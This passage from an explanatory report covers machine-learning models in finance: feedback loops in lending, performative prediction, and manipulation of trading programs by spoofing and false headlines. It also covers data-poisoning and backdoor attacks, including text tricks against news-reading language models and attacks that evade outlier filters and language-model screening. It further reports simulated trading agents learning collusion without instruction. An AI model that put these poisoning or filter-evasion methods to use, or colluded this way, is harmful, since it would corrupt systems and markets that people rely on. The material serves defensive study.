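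Zillow's investors give a less flattering account in a lawsuit. They allege that by early 2021 the company was buying too few homes, so it began a programme called Project Ketchup, in which managers raised offers above the figure from the algorithm and the pricing analysts. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington records the claim that Zillow raised offers by 4% to 8% on average between about June and August 2021. A later order, which Zillow (2026) included in its papers to the US Supreme Court, describes increases of up to 7% and purchases that more than doubled in a single quarter. It also records the claim that Zillow caused the renovation backlog by cutting contractors' pay, which led them to turn down work.

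These are allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual increases until later in November 2021, which suggests that the two sides disagree about the increases' importance and disclosure, not whether they happened. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had backed Zillow's petition. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

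An increase of 4% to 8% is about as large as the 5% to 7% loss that Zillow expected. If the investors are right, much of the loss came from people overruling the model. But the managers had a reason to overrule it: according to the same complaint, it had been underestimating price growth. A correction that was sensible in May could have been badly wrong by September. Public records don't show whether the models updated themselves without approval, so the Zillow case is better evidence about drift than about self-learning.

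Any company that buys this way also has a selection problem. Suppose its valuations are $20,000 too high half the time and $20,000 too low the other half. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys, even though its valuations are right on average.

### The borrowers a lender never sees

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Suppose a credit model refuses any group of applicants whose default rate it estimates at 12% or more. A new group starts to apply, perhaps people in a recently created type of job, and their true default rate is 5%. The lender makes 20 loans to them. The chance of at least three defaults is

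1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ − 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 7.5%

Three defaults in 20 loans is a rate of 15%, so the model rejects further applicants from the group. This is a chance correlation like those described earlier, but the lender now collects no new repayment data from the group, so it would not find out even if the group's default rate were 5% for the next decade.

If none of a group's first 20 borrowers defaults, which happens 36% of the time, the model rates the group as safer than it is. The lender then makes more loans, and the defaults on those loans correct the estimate. When an error leads the lender to refuse a group, there are no new loans to correct it, so the model continues to overestimate the risk of some groups that had a bad start. If 100 groups like the one in this example applied, the lender would wrongly shut out seven or eight of them. A model that retrained every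 night would probably shut out more, because any of its many updates could come during a group's bad run.

If the lender trains the model only on recent years, the 20 loans eventually drop out of the data. The model then has no evidence about the group, and whether the lender lends to the group again depends on how the model scores applicants from groups missing from its data.

Credit bureau records may also show a lender that people it refused repaid loans from someone else, but only if another lender approved them. If every lender used the same model, any group the model refused would have no loans anywhere, and so no repayments to record. Bholat and colleagues warned that banks using the same supplier's model could start to behave alike, and the Bank of England has raised the possibility that common weaknesses in widely used models could leave some households without a service.

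### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general theory of models that change their own data in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with parameters θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises the expected loss on data from D(θ*)

A firm that retrains a stable model on the data it helped to create gets the same model back.

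A lender that charges more interest to people it considers risky could produce an effect like this, because higher payments push more of them into default. Suppose a group's default rate is 4% plus half of whatever the model predicts. If the model predicts 4%, the rate is 6%. After retraining, the model predicts 6% and the rate rises to 7%. With further retraining, the rate rises to 7.5% and eventually settles at 8%. The prediction then matches the outcome, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong, even though half of the defaults are caused by the higher interest that the prediction led the lender to charge.

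A stable model is therefore not necessarily the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that model produces. In the loan example, with the squared difference between prediction and outcome as the loss, the stable model has an average loss of 0.074. A model that predicts no defaults would have a loss of 0.04. It would be wrong about the 4% of borrowers who default, but its low interest rates would prevent another 4% from defaulting. Ordinary retraining never finds this model because it ignores the model's effect on the data.

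Retraining doesn't always settle either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how much the slope of the loss changes with the data and parameters, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the loan example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1. If the default rate were 4% plus 1.2 times the prediction, the predictions would rise from 4% to 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and keep rising. The researchers also simulated loan applicants who changed their details to get better scores, and found that retraining settled when applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly.

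The model that refuses the new group also meets the definition of stability, because it produces no data about the group that could conflict with its estimate of 15%. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that one set of parameters always fits the data better than the others. With no loans to the group, every estimate for it fits equally well.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

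Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar one-sided error in simulated markets. Their paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) examines whether self-learning trading programs could end up colluding without instructions to do so or any way to communicate.

In each round of the simulation, a few programs know what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total demand. A large order earns more if the price doesn't move, but it pushes the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces every program's profit. Competing programs would therefore trade heavily and earn less than a cartel, whose members would place smaller orders.

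The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with the estimated value of every order size in every situation, and updates an estimate after trying that order size. Early on, the programs often choose at random, but later they nearly always choose the order size with the highest estimate. Over millions of rounds, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

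Dou and colleagues identified two mechanisms that stop trading programs from trading aggressively. When there is little random trading, a program can tell from the price that a rival has traded aggressively, and it responds by doing the same. The threat of this response deters the others. When random trading is heavy, the threat doesn't work because no program can tell who moved the price, but the programs still hold back because of biased learning, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

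Suppose a large order earns $50 on average, but random trading means that it either gains $250 or loses $150. A small order earns $40 on average, and always between $30 and $50. Ignoring future profits, the program updates its estimate as follows:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest profit

If both estimates start at the true averages, the program tries the large order. A $150 loss lowers that estimate to 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 150 = $30. The program then switches to small orders, whose estimate always stays above $30, so it returns to large orders only if it picks one at random. If the large order had gained $250 instead, its estimate would have risen to $70, the program would have used it again, and later results would have pulled the estimate back down. Large orders are more exposed to bad luck because a random price move costs more on a larger position. If all the programs stop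 using them, each benefits from the others' smaller orders.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real markets. The simulated programs all learn the same way, over millions of rounds in a market whose rules don't change. A real market may change many times before such a program has learned anything. Real firms use different methods, and a new competitor could profit by trading more aggressively. A trading firm can also use market data to estimate roughly what a large order would have earned, without placing it. Autonomous trading programs also do not appear to be widely used, as the first section described.

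A historical record can't show how a market would have reacted to different trades, so researchers have little choice but to simulate. Cohen and colleagues make this case for simulators, but warn that the simulators depend on explicit choices about how the other traders behave. The biased-learning result is easier to believe than the one about threats, because it requires only noisy profits and a program that stops trying things that went badly. The study shows that collusive outcomes are possible without intent, but not how likely they are.

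### Lending to people the model would refuse

The lender can remedy this directly through deliberate exploration, which means granting a few randomly chosen loans that its model would refuse. If it approves 5% of the applicants the model would refuse, it can count each of these loans 20 times in training to represent the whole group.

The cost of lending to groups that were previously refused depends mainly on how many of the refusals were right. Suppose a lender earns $800 on a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on one that defaults. On average, it earns $460 per loan if 5% of a group's loans default and loses $220 per loan if 15% do. It has refused 20 groups, of which 18 would default at 15% and two at 5%. Making 100 loans to each group would lose $396,000 on the 18 bad groups and earn $92,000 on the two good ones, for a net cost of $304,000.

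If each of the good groups then takes 1,000 loans a year, the lender gains $920,000 a year and quickly recovers the cost of the test. If each takes only 100, the lender gains $92,000 a year and needs more than three years to recover the cost, on top of the year or more it waits to see who repays. About one in six of the bad groups would have fewer than 12 defaults in 100 loans by luck, so the lender would start lending to them too. It would correct this mistake after seeing how those loans turn out.

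The fairness problem is harder. Two people with identical applications get different answers because of a random draw, and the one who was refused may reasonably object. But the one who got the loan may be worse off. In a group with a 15% default rate, 15 of the 100 borrowers get a default on their records so that the lender can improve its model. They didn't agree to take part in an experiment, and they come from the groups that the model already rates as poor risks. Not exploring is also unfair, because it can shut out a whole group for years over three unlucky loans, and nobody in the group can prove the model wrong.

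A lender can reduce the harm by exploring only among people who pass a basic affordability check and by keeping the loans small. But small loans are easier to repay, so they may not show much about how the same people would handle large ones. British banks got an extreme version of this data by accident in 2020. Bholat and colleagues describe how the government guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan and lenders approved them without assessing creditworthiness. The loan records include many businesses that a model would have refused, but they are a poor guide to ordinary lending because the businesses borrowed during a pandemic and the government bore the losses.

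A cheaper precaution is to make the model react less to 20 loans. The lender could begin each new group's record with 100 imaginary loans, five of them defaults. Three real defaults in 20 would then give an estimate of 8 in 120, or 6.7%, and the lending would continue. But a group with a true default rate of 15% would typically get about 230 loans before the model refused it, at a loss of around $51,000.

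Exploration makes the most sense where each trial is cheap and the result comes quickly. A card bank can text the customer about a payment it has blocked and get a label without risking any money, as long as the criminal doesn't have the phone. A trading firm can place small test orders and see the result in seconds. A mortgage lender would do better to start with the imaginary loans and the credit bureau's records, because deliberately granting mortgages that will probably fail would be expensive and borrowers could lose their homes.

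## False orders, prices and headlines

Decision-time manipulation means giving a model a false or misleading input so that it makes a bad decision. Unlike data poisoning, it doesn't require tampering with the training data, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Suppose a thief makes a foreign merchant look domestic to the card-fraud model from the first section. A large payment to this new merchant should have a total of −1 and score 27%. Without the 2.5 for "abroad", the total is −3.5 and the score is about 3%, so the bank lets the payment through. The bank can later rerun the saved version of the model that scored the payment, this time with the true country. The error came from the input if the score returns to 27%, and from the model if it stays near 3%.

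A self-learning model can also train on the false input. When the cardholder complains, the bank changes the payment's label to "fraud", but it may never discover that the recorded country was wrong too. The record then affects the model as if a poisoner had altered it.

### A "poisoning" attack on a fixed model

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied an attacker who alters the recent values that a forecaster's model uses. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its own past values. In the paper's small example,

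forecast = 0.5 × latest value − 0.6 × the value before it

If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.4. The forecaster then treats 0.4 as a real value and gets −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

Suppose an attacker can raise one of the two past values by 0.2 and wants a higher forecast for Friday. Raising Tuesday's value lifts the forecast for Wednesday but lowers Friday's to about −0.84. Raising Monday's value lowers the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday but lifts Friday's to about −0.70. With more past values and more days to forecast, the best choice is hard to guess, so Alfeld and colleagues calculate it. Their attacker chooses the alterations that minimise

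w₁ × (forecast₁ − target₁)² + … + wₕ × (forecastₕ − targetₕ)²

without exceeding a budget. The targets are the forecasts that the attacker wants for the next h days, and each weight w sets how much that day matters. The attacker may not need inside knowledge of the model. Anyone who sees the three forecasts above, and knows Tuesday's value and that the model uses two past values, can solve for 0.5 and −0.6.

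The researchers used US natural-gas prices from 2014 to fit a model that predicts each price from five past values, then forecast the next ten days. One attacker wanted the forecasts for the fifth and tenth days to be 0.15 above the average price, and another wanted them 0.15 below it. Each could only raise past prices, by 0.1 in total. The first attacker came very close to the best result that any alteration could have produced. The second produced the dip on the tenth day but not the one on the fifth, because the limits ruled out the alterations it needed.

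Alfeld and colleagues describe the model as fixed, although their paper's title refers to data poisoning. They compare their attacker to a spammer who rewords a message to get past a trained filter. The attack would also become data poisoning if the forecaster later refitted the model on the altered prices, but the experiment does not include that step.

The gas experiment measures how far the forecasts moved, not how much money anyone lost. The attacker alters the prices at no cost, whereas a real trader would have to buy gas to push up its price. The attacker also sees all the past values before altering any. This assumption fits a company that misreports its own figures, but not a trader who has to act day by day. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) later extended the attack to an attacker who acts step by step.

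### Two day traders and a pricing program

In 2007, two Norwegian day traders found a way to mislead a pricing program with real trades. Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading, placed orders to buy and sell several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange and earned the gap between the two prices. Its program moved both prices after each trade, no matter how few shares changed hands. According to a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the two men did not know each other and discovered this weakness separately.

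Suppose the program bids 99 kroner for a share and offers it at 101, raising both prices by 1 krone after every purchase and lowering both by 1 krone after every sale. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes five purchases of 10 shares each at prices rising from 102 to 106. The program now bids 105, and the trader sells 350 shares at 105, 350 at 104 and 350 at 103. The trader has spent 106,200 kroner and received 109,200, a profit of 3,000. The five small purchases cost only 5,200 kroner, but they raised the bid as much as five large ones would have.

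The prosecution covered 42 such episodes by one trader and 30 by the other between November 2007 and March 2008. The traders gained 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, before brokerage fees. A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in October 2010. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

The Supreme Court judges broadly agreed that the trades had sent misleading signals and created an artificial price, and so fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The lead judge still voted "with doubt" to acquit, relying on an unwritten exception for conduct the legislature had not meant to punish. She noted that the traders had acted openly and could do little harm to the wider market, and that Timber Hill had stopped its irrational repricing. According to the main dissent, a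 human dealer would soon have noticed the losses, but the program kept creating false prices for months.

The court established how the program responded to each trade, so the role of automation is clear. But the judgment describes a preprogrammed system, not one that learned.

### Orders that the trader means to cancel

In spoofing, a trader places orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. These orders mislead programs that read the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting on an exchange. One common input is

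imbalance = (shares wanted − shares offered) / (shares wanted + shares offered)

Suppose a share trades at $50, with orders waiting to buy 5,000 shares and to sell 5,000. A program forecasts that the price will change by 5 cents times the imbalance, which is the number of shares in buy orders minus the number in sell orders, divided by the total. The imbalance is now zero. A spoofer who wants to sell 2,000 shares places orders to buy 15,000 just below the best price. The imbalance rises to (20,000 − 5,000) / 25,000, or 0.6, and the program forecasts a price of $50.03. It buys the spoofer's 2,000 shares at $50.02, and the spoofer cancels the buy orders.

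The spoofer has gained $40 compared with selling at $50. The trick carries some risk, because the orders are real until the spoofer cancels them. If a large seller fills them first, the spoofer owns 15,000 shares and loses $150 for every cent that the price falls.

The US has explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010, and in 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle charges that its traders had spoofed metals and Treasury markets. Intent is hard to prove because honest traders also cancel most of their orders as they adjust to price changes. A single cancelled order looks the same whether or not the trader was spoofing, so investigators look for repeated patterns, such as large orders that always disappear just after a small trade on the other side.

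### An old story about United Airlines

According to Google's *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), its crawler, a program that scans websites, found a new link late on 6 September 2008 in the list of popular business stories on the Florida Sun-Sentinel's site. The link led to a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. Google's program gave the article a 2008 date, according to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008).

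Two days later, a researcher at a financial newsletter found the story in a routine search for bankruptcies. The newsletter's head said that the researcher had thought it was new because of the date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*. The researcher posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, the screens on which many professional investors follow markets. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, give the prices that followed:

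| Time in New York, 8 September 2008 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg terminals | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

CJR reports that Bloomberg first published a denial from the airline at 11:06, just before the halt, but Carvalho and colleagues put it at 11:16.

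Automation helped bring the story back, because a program indexed it, but a person passed it on without checking it. Most of the fall happened between 10:57 and 11:00. That speed suggests that trading programs were selling, but it doesn't show how much of the selling they did. The article's mention of a 97-cent share price was a strong clue to its age, because the shares were trading at about $12.

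### The false White House tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Press Herald gives the time as 1:08 p.m. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion during a three-minute fall, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Oil fell, while gold and the dollar rose.

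People often cite this case as proof that programs traded on a false headline. Scientific American relayed a claim from the Wall Street Journal that programs scanning news feeds had treated the tweet as true and sold automatically. Daily Maverick (2013) was more cautious, reporting that "some traders" blamed automatic trading. That is a reasonable guess, since such programs existed and prices moved within moments, but people can also read a tweet and sell in seconds. These reports do not show how much of the selling came from programs that read news, and other programs may have reacted only to the falling price.

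The Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. US prosecutors later indicted two alleged members, and the US Department of Justice named the Associated Press among the group's targets. Both men were still at large in May 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018). The group said its aim was political, so the effect on share prices may have been incidental.

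### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April 2025, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Connecticut Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) reports that at about 10:11, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers claimed that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim within minutes, CNBC showed it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC.

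The S&P 500 erased that morning's losses and was up as much as 3.4%, according to NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025). It added more than $2.5 trillion within seven minutes, then lost it again after the White House denied the report of a tariff pause. The rise and fall took about 15 minutes. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) put the swing at 8% in about half an hour.

Human traders cheered on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at about 10:12, and the head trader at one firm shouted the news across the room. Some trading programs probably reacted too, buying either because they read the headline or because prices were rising, but it is unclear from these accounts how many did.

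Connecticut Public cites market data that measure the swing from 10:08, three minutes before the earliest post that reporters found. Shares may already have been rising for another reason, or the claim may have been circulating elsewhere. The person behind the small account said the claim came from "trading desks".

This headline spread without a hack, unlike the White House tweet. The small account had a blue verification badge, which X sells to users, and the later reports came from established news organisations. A program that waited for a second source before buying would have found several, but they were repeating one another.

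### How far experiments on trading models resemble an attack

Researchers have tested decision-time attacks on trading models more directly. Zeng and colleagues describe one type that moves every input slightly in the direction that changes the model's output most. They report that it can make forecasts less accurate and cause cumulative trading losses, citing the share-price study by Gallagher and colleagues as an example. Other attacks change only a few points in a price series, or use a substitute model when the real one is secret.

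Small changes can add up because a model combines many inputs. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's return from the last 30 daily returns, and its parameters have an average size of 0.05. An attacker shifts each past return by 0.1 percentage points, up if its parameter is positive and down if it is negative. This raises the forecast by 30 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.15 percentage points. If the model normally forecasts returns between −0.1% and 0.1%, that is enough to turn any "sell" into a "buy".

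A researcher can make these changes by editing a file, but an attacker in a real market would have to trade on all 30 days, before knowing what the model would forecast at the end. Suppose moving the closing price by 0.1% takes $200,000 of trading each day, and the attacker loses 0.1% of that, or $200, to fees and poor prices. A single false signal would then cost $6,000, and other traders' orders could spoil it on any day. Some of the attacks that Zeng and colleagues list are more realistic because they include limits based on how much trading a market can absorb.

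Programs that read the order book are easier to mislead, because a trader can change their inputs for a few seconds without completing a trade. The threat is therefore more realistic for fast models used on thinly traded shares, where a modest order changes the book a lot.

Some trading systems now use a language model to rate each headline as good or bad for a company, then trade on the rating. An attacker can invent the news or disguise its text. Zeng and colleagues describe how invisible characters and letters that look identical to others can make software process a text differently from how a person reads it. If one letter in a company's name comes from another alphabet, for example, a person sees the usual name, but the software may fail to match it to the company's shares.

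The tariff headline contained no such tricks. It was clear and plausible, and a language model that understood it perfectly would have rated it as very good news. Better comprehension would have helped only if the system had also checked the claim against what Hassett said.

Real losses are hard to estimate from these simulations. Zeng and colleagues caution that results are difficult to reproduce because firms keep their data and systems private, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. A simulation may also assume that the firm can trade any amount at the recorded price. This can overstate the damage if the market could not have absorbed the firm's orders, or understate it if the firm's own selling would have pushed the price down further.

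### When the false signal becomes a training record

A firm that trains a model on news stores each headline with the price change that followed. What the model learns from a false headline depends on when the firm measures that change. United Airlines' shares were down 75% seven minutes after the summary appeared, but only 8% at the close.

Suppose the firm has stored 20 genuine bankruptcy headlines, each followed by an average fall of 60% over either period. If it measures the change after seven minutes, adding the false story raises the average fall to 60.7%, so the model would sell slightly more aggressively after the next bankruptcy headline. If the firm measures the change at the close, the average drops to 57.5%, and the model would react slightly too weakly to real bankruptcies. Neither version can learn to distinguish old stories from new ones unless the firm also records something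 like the article's age.

The false tariff headline is even harder to learn from because two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, though not China. A model that had learned on Monday to bet against such headlines would have lost money on Wednesday.

An agent with a memory could also store the false headline as a fact, miss the correction and act on the headline later, even if its model is never retrained.

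Learning can also protect a model. A pricing program that learned from its own profits might have stopped raising its prices so readily after runs of small purchases, because those runs tended to come just before a loss. But a patient attacker could exploit this by making small purchases ahead of genuine price rises until the program responded to them again. This would poison the program's training data so that the attacker could mislead it later.

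### Do markets correct the error in time?

Arguably, none of this matters much because markets correct false news within minutes. Traders who know that a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which pushes the price back. United Airlines' shares had already recovered from $3 to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading. The White House tweet and the tariff headline each affected prices only briefly. A pension fund that did not trade during those minutes lost almost nothing, and the tweet would barely have affected a model that used only daily closing prices.

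But a price recovery does not help a firm that has already sold. If a program had sold 10,000 United Airlines shares at $5 and bought them back at $11.25 when trading resumed, its firm would have lost $62,500. Somebody who bought at $3 and held until the close would have more than tripled their money at the expense of firms like this one. Rivals who correct the price therefore give firms more reason to avoid such mistakes.

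Prices can also take much longer than a few minutes to correct. Carvalho and colleagues used the S&P 500, an index of airline shares and the price of oil to estimate what United Airlines' shares would have been worth without the false story. The shares were still unusually far below this estimate after three trading sessions, and matched it only on the seventh day. Shares in four other large US airlines fell 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed 2.5% to 5.3% lower, although the story was not about those airlines.

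This evidence comes from one event, in the week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the model accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the airline's returns. The slow recovery could partly reflect bad news that the model leaves out. Carvalho and colleagues checked the most obvious possibility by adding a measure of US banks' health, and their conclusions did not change. Their evidence is enough to reject the claim that prices always recover fully within minutes, but it does not show that slow recoveries are common.

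A manipulator may need very little time. The Norwegian judgment cites a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a trader who held a share price artificially low for one second, bought 4,350 shares, and could gain nearly 10% within minutes. The court ruled that an artificial price does not have to last any particular period to count as manipulation.

In the Timber Hill case, the price returned to its earlier level within minutes each time, yet the two traders repeated the trick for months. They argued that they were correcting the market, because they exploited an inefficient program until its owner fixed it. The lead judge gave this argument some weight. The dissenting judge thought the traders should have reported the fault to the regulator instead of using it 72 times between them.

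## Screening data and controlling updates

A payment can change the card-fraud model only if it enters the bank's database, passes any screening and is used in a training run, and the bank then deploys the retrained model. The bank can intervene at each of these steps.

### Knowing where a record came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was handled. For a card payment, this could include which processor sent it, when it arrived, which program converted the currency, and who set or changed the label. A digital signature protects part of this history. The processor computes the signature from the file and a secret key, and the bank checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if even one amount has changed since then. The US National Security Agency recommends signatures for trusted revisions of data, so that a later change to a label would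 need a valid signature too. The guidance identifies poisoned data, drift and the data supply chain as the three main areas of risk.

Access control limits who can make changes. A bank can let investigators propose a new label but require a colleague to approve it, and keep a log that neither of them can edit. This is the most direct defence against an employee who flips labels, but it slows honest corrections, and two employees working together can defeat it.

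A signature shows who sent a record, not whether the record is accurate or typical. The processor that sent cents instead of dollars would have signed its faulty files correctly. The attackers who planted a backdoor with 250 honest payments would have left a genuine history. Provenance helps more once the bank suspects a problem. The bank could then find the three million payments that the processor sent during a faulty month and divide the amounts by 100, instead of deleting a month of data.

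Provenance also lets the bank limit how much it learns from any one source. Suppose the 250 backdoor payments came from ten accounts. If the bank counts at most five payments with the rare detail from each account, 50 remain. The score of a large payment to a new merchant abroad still falls from 27% to about 11% when the trigger is present, so the attack works. If the bank counts only one per account, the score falls only to about 21%, and the bank still blocks the payment. But this strict limit discards a lot of legitimate evidence about rare details, and attackers can open more accounts.

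### Deleting outliers

Before training begins, an outlier filter deletes records that are unlike the rest. A simple one calculates the average fraudulent payment and the average honest payment, measures how far each record is from the average for its own label, and deletes the furthest 5% of each group.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this filter and four others in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each of the other four deleted a different kind of record: those far from the average along the line between the two groups, those that a preliminary model fitted badly, those that departed from the main patterns of variation, and those far from their nearest neighbours. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters.

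They then designed attacks to evade the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even though each filter deleted 5% of the data.

To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker puts the poisoned records close together, so each has near neighbours. This doesn't work against filters based on averages, because 3% of the data barely moves an average. Against those filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful records within the accepted range. To get past the filter that deletes badly fitted records, the attacker picks bad parameters in advance and adds records that those parameters fit well. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for common linear models, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned records, one with each label, to do as much damage as with a more varied set. Deleting exact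 duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. An outsider attacking a bank would know far less, and would need 2.7 million payments to poison 3% of the bank's 90 million records. The result is good evidence that outlier filters offer no guarantee, but only weak evidence that an outsider could ruin a bank's model this way.

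Some poisoned records are close to the rest of the data. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) examines an attack that puts tightly packed records near the average of one class but gives them the label of the other. One of the paper's defences deletes records that are unusually close to their neighbours, and it identified the poison perfectly in two sets of images. The nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues tested does the opposite, deleting records that are unusually far from their neighbours. A bank that used both could delete its most unusual frauds and thousands of nearly identical subscription payments from its training data.

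### What the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 found

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors and reports more than 3,000 new experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on only two sets of small, simple images. Defences that worked on handwritten digits often failed on a large collection of photographs. Some reduced accuracy even when there was no attack. On images in 100 classes, average accuracy without poison ranged from 3.6% with one defence to 82.4% with another. The experiments used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the worst results, but a bank that doesn't know whether it is under attack would find it hard to tune a defence.

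Tables of customer data are closer to finance than photographs are. *CatBack* (2025) planted backdoors in tables and tried to remove them with spectral signatures, a method that looks for records pushing a trained network's internal values in the same unusual direction. The method failed to detect or remove the poisoned records in more than 75% of cases.

A screening method can fail if it depends on a model that was trained on the poisoned data. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) examined a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing 3% of the labels in a set of photographs, without altering the pictures. They checked whether each label matched the labels of the most similar pictures. When they measured similarity with a network trained on the suspect labels, the check scored 0.546, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With a network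 not trained on those labels, it scored 0.967. The first network had learned to treat the mislabelled pictures as belonging to the wrong class. A bank should therefore avoid using its own fraud model to decide which fraud labels look wrong.

Dey and Islam also retrained the network after each defence to see whether the backdoor still worked. In one case, a well-known defence called SPECTRE stopped the attack but deleted 20% of every class, so the card bank would lose 18,000 of its 90,000 fraud records. A check based on the independent network deleted 6% and left a more accurate and safer model. But in three harder cases, about a quarter of the attack survived this check. In one of these, a rival method was better at detecting false labels but left 2.6 times as many successful attacks after retraining. A high detection rate is therefore not enough reason for a firm to choose a defence.

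Text is also hard to screen. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that one attack on the language model Gemma-3 succeeded 98% of the time in the control condition, 96% after another language model had screened the training data, and 70% after a model had paraphrased it.

Most of this evidence comes from image and text models that researchers train once. Zeng and colleagues point out that general research on attacks tends to leave out the constraints specific to finance, including continuous retraining. The evaluations show that success on one benchmark is a poor guide to success on another, but they can't show which defence would work best in a bank.

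### Comparing a whole batch with a baseline

A filter that examines records one at a time can miss a shift in the whole batch. Lenders commonly look for such a shift with the population stability index. They divide customers into bands by score, or by an input such as income, and compute

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a band's share of customers in the baseline and a is its current share. Each term is zero if the share hasn't changed and positive if it has, so a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another. Lenders conventionally treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

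Suppose a lender has three bands, and customers gradually move from the low-risk band to the high-risk one:

| Month | Low / medium / high risk | Index against previous month | Index against first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% | – | – |
| 2 | 40% / 30% / 30% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 30% / 30% / 40% | 0.058 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.063 | 0.550 |

A lender that compares each month's customers only with the previous month's may get no alarm even as the share of high-risk customers gradually rises from 20% to 50%. To detect such a change, the lender must keep the baseline fixed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual baseline as the data on which the lender developed the model. But a script that retrains a self-learning model every month may also replace the baseline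 every month, so gradual changes could again go unnoticed.

A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. If customers' behavior has changed permanently, the alarm stays on and staff learn to ignore it. Someone then has to approve a new baseline and record the reason.

The index also depends on the number of customers and bands. With ten bands and only 90 new customers, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.1. With a million payments, an attacker could move 5,000 from the lowest band to the highest and change the index by less than 0.001. The index doesn't measure outcomes, so it barely changes when criminals switch from foreign to domestic payments while customers shop as before.

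### Estimates that resist extreme values

If poisoned or faulty records get into the training run, the bank can still limit their influence, for example by using the median instead of the mean. Suppose the bank has 20 groups of loans. Nineteen have a loss rate of 2%, and the twentieth has a recorded rate of 100%. That one record raises the mean from 2% to (19 × 2% + 100%) / 20, or 6.9%, but leaves the median at 2%.

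But the 100% could be real. If it is, and the groups are the same size, a lender that prices its loans to cover losses of 2% loses 4.9% of everything it lends. Insurers and lenders often make or lose most of their money on rare, large losses, so an estimate that ignores them can be worse than one distorted by a false record.

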